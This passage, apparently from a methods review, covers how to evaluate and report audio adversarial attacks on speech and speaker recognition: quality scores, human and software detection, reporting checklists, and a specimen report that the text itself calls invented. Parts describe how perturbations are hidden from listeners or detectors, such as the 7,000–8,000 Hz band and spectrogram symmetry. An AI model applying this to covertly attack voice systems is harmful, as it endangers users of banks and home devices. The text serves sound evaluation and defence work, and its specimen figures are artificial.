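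The paper reports six automatic quality scores but does not explain how it turns them into Q. Against one detector, the masked attack had a median STOI of 0.987 and a median PEAQ of −2.00, which is halfway between imperceptible and very annoying. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these become 0.99 and 0.50. If the attack changed the map completely, its AFS could be either number, depending on which score was used for Q. The choice could also change which attack ranks higher, since the masked attack had a better ViSQOL score than a rival (4.64 against 4.46) but a worse PEAQ score (−2.00 against −1.80).

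Multiplying also lets a large change to the map make up for poor sound quality. In the overall ranking, an attack that Kitłowski and colleagues describe as easily audible came slightly ahead of one with acceptable quality (mean ranks of 5.00 and 5.83).

Scionis and colleagues instead summarise the whole curve by measuring the area between a defence's curve and the best result at each level. This avoids choosing one level, but in audio the area would depend on the range of levels and on whether the axis showed decibels or amplitude. Any of these scores can be convenient for sorting a long list, provided the paper also reports success and audibility separately.

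### Detection by people and by software

An attack that people can't hear may still be easy for software to detect. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* made this argument in 2021 about voice biometrics, which banks use to identify callers. A bank's staff can listen to a suspicious call, and its software can inspect the signal at each stage of processing. The paper concludes that an attacker's audio must sound plausible to a trained listener and pass the software checks, but it can differ audibly from the original.

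Plausibility depends on the setting. In the paper's study, 119 online participants trained on six labelled examples and then rated clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. They rated an attack hidden in a song as abnormal 93.7% of the time. A song is unexpected from a caller who is proving their identity, whether or not listeners can make out a command in it. Participants also rated naturally noisy recordings as abnormal 46.2% of the time, so a test of plausibility needs noisy recordings without attacks for comparison.

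Moving a perturbation to frequencies that people hear less well can make it easier for software to remove or detect. In the paper's filter test, one attack put its perturbation between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz, where people hear less well, and reduced a speaker recogniser's accuracy to 31.3%. When the researchers first removed everything above 7,000 Hz, accuracy was 79.3%, and with a cutoff of 6,500 Hz it was 92%. Ordinary speech systems already weaken most sound above 7,000 Hz, so unusual power there is also a warning sign of an attack.

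Another check requires no listening. The full spectrogram of a real-valued waveform has a mirror symmetry, and attacks that edited the spectrogram directly broke it, so one line of code could detect them. Attackers who know about this check can preserve the symmetry, but according to the paper, doing so took a larger perturbation and more computation.

The argument applies best to organisations that control the whole system and have staff to investigate alarms. On a home device with no such checks, the people in the room may be the only ones who could notice an attack.

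Papers should report detection by software separately from listening tests, and include the detector's false alarm rate. Suppose one call in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of ordinary calls. In 100,000 calls, it would catch 90 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real.

### What to report

In the lists below, "published" means experiments or measurement standards show why the item matters, and "inferred" means the reason comes from calculation or general principles of testing. The first list applies to all attacks that add sound.

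| Item | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, units and reference | The same maximum norm gave Torp and colleagues an average SNR of 38.5 dB on one collection of sounds and 35.1 dB on another | Published |
| Averaging window | A short burst has a higher SNR when the file is longer | Inferred |
| Distribution and worst cases | In Makarov and colleagues' tests, SNRs typically had a standard deviation of 5 dB or more | Published |
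| Speech and pauses separately | Vadillo and Santana's listeners often heard perturbations that met a limit for the whole clip | Published |
| Playback level | A higher volume can make noise in pauses audible | Inferred |
| Listening-test design, numbers of people and clips, and confidence intervals | People notice more when they can compare a clip with the original, and small tests miss modest differences | Published for design, inferred for numbers |
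| Definition of success, with several thresholds | Xie and colleagues' success rate fell from 76.5% to 14.6% with a stricter threshold | Published |
| Success at several levels | Attacks and defences can change rank | Published |
| Detection by named software, with false alarms | Software can find sounds that people miss, but may also flag ordinary audio | Published for detection, inferred for false alarms |

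A typical example can't replace the distribution across all attacked clips. Liao and colleagues show one attacked clip whose spectrogram has a correlation of 0.97 with the original's, but readers can't tell much from it about their worst clip.

A study can also report two kinds of listening test. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), on attacks against detectors of fake singing, had 20 people with a background in music judge clips in isolation and also compare them with the originals.

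Tests with a loudspeaker need these items too:

| Item | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SPL of the speech and of the perturbation, at the microphone and at the listener | When they come from different places, their ratio can differ by more than 25 dB between the two positions | Inferred |
| Frequency weighting and time setting | A-weighting takes 16 dB off a 125 Hz tone that a microphone may pick up at nearly full strength | Published |
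| Distances and angles | Success can fall sharply within a few metres or when the source moves to the side | Published |
| Room size and reverberation | Attacks that worked in simulated rooms have failed in a real office | Published |
| Noise floor | Background sound can stop an attack from working or hide it from people | Published for success, inferred for hiding |
| Devices and their settings | One attack's average success ranged from 22% to 48% across pairs of loudspeakers and phones | Published |
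| Number of repeats | A few plays leave the success rate very uncertain | Inferred |
| Clean-replay control | The room and equipment can cause errors without an attack | Published |

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* covers several of these items. It names the loudspeaker (a JBL Go 3) and the microphone (built into a Lenovo ThinkPad), and it reports averages over ten plays of each attack. Even ten successes in ten plays would be consistent with a true success rate of about 70%. Repeated plays of one file show only how much playback varies, so a study also needs many different files.

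### A completed specimen

The following report is invented. It describes attack B from the earlier example, with one loudspeaker playing the speech and the perturbation together. All intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recordings | 60 sentences from six speakers, 4 to 8 seconds each, sampled at 16,000 Hz |
| Measure | SNR = 10 log₁₀(Σx²/Σδ²) over the whole file, with the unaltered recording as reference |
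| Level reached | 25.0 dB on average, standard deviation 0.1 dB |
| Speech and pauses | 26 dB during speech and −8 dB in pauses; −14 dB in the pauses of the worst recording |
| Definition of success | The transcript matches the attacker's phrase exactly |
| Success from files | 27 of 60 at 30 dB (33% to 58%); 48 of 60 at 25 dB (68% to 88%); 57 of 60 at 20 dB (86% to 98%) |
| Level for 50% success | About 29.3 dB, by interpolation |
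| Software detection | A named detector flagged 24 of the 60 attacked files at 25 dB and 10 of 1,000 clean files |
| Room | Office of 50 cubic metres, reverberation time 0.5 seconds, door closed |
| Devices | One loudspeaker and two phones, with models and volume settings listed; noise reduction and automatic gain control off |
| Positions | Phone 1 metre in front of the loudspeaker, listener 2 metres in front |
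| Level at the phone | Speech 63 dB SPL, perturbation 38 dB SPL |
| Level at the listener | Speech 62 dB SPL, perturbation 37 dB SPL |
| Method for levels | Unweighted equivalent levels from 100 to 8,000 Hz; perturbation measured alone with 30 dB of extra gain, then corrected |
| Noise floor | 32 dB SPL at both positions, in the same frequency range |
| Success over the air at 25 dB | 312 of 600 plays (five plays of each file on each phone), or 52%; 60% on one phone and 44% on the other; interval 43% to 61%, allowing for repeated files |
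| Clean replay | Word error rate of 4%; the attacker's phrase never appeared in 600 plays |
| ABX test at the listener's seat | 24 people, ten trials each; 156 of 240 correct, or 65%; interval 56% to 73%, allowing for repeated listeners; individual scores from 4 to 10 out of 10 |
| Clips judged alone at the same seat | The same people reported tampering in 30% of attacked clips and 18% of clean ones |
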